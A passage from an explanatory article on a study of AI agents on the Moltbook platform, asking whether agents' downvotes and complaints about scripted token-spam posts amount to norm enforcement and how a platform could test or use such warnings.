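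Votes provide a better test than words because a downvote is a small sanction that any agent could impose. Only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected received a downvote. This is partly because agents seldom voted on comments at all, but about 180,000 comments received an upvote.

### Does this count as norm enforcement?

The evidence suggests that agents sometimes object when other accounts misbehave, but it doesn't show that their objections changed anything. Unlike an agent designed for enforcement, a complaining agent on Moltbook couldn't remove a post or slow its author down. The accounts behind the token posts were also probably running scripts that never read replies.

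It is also unclear whether the objections were the agents' own. An owner annoyed by the token posts could have told an agent to complain, and the 305 complaints could represent 300 owners or 20. This matters a good deal for claims about how agents behave when left alone, but less to a platform that only wants to know whether warnings work, because a warning could work whoever thought of sending it. Moltbook could have tested whether they work by hiding a random selection of warnings and comparing what the original posters did next when the warning was hidden and when it was visible, counting each owner once.

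The complaints could also have helped a moderator. Every mbc-20 post carried the same short piece of code, which the researchers could detect with a simple text search. A moderator who had read a few complaints could have blocked the whole format with one filter, at least until the scripts changed.
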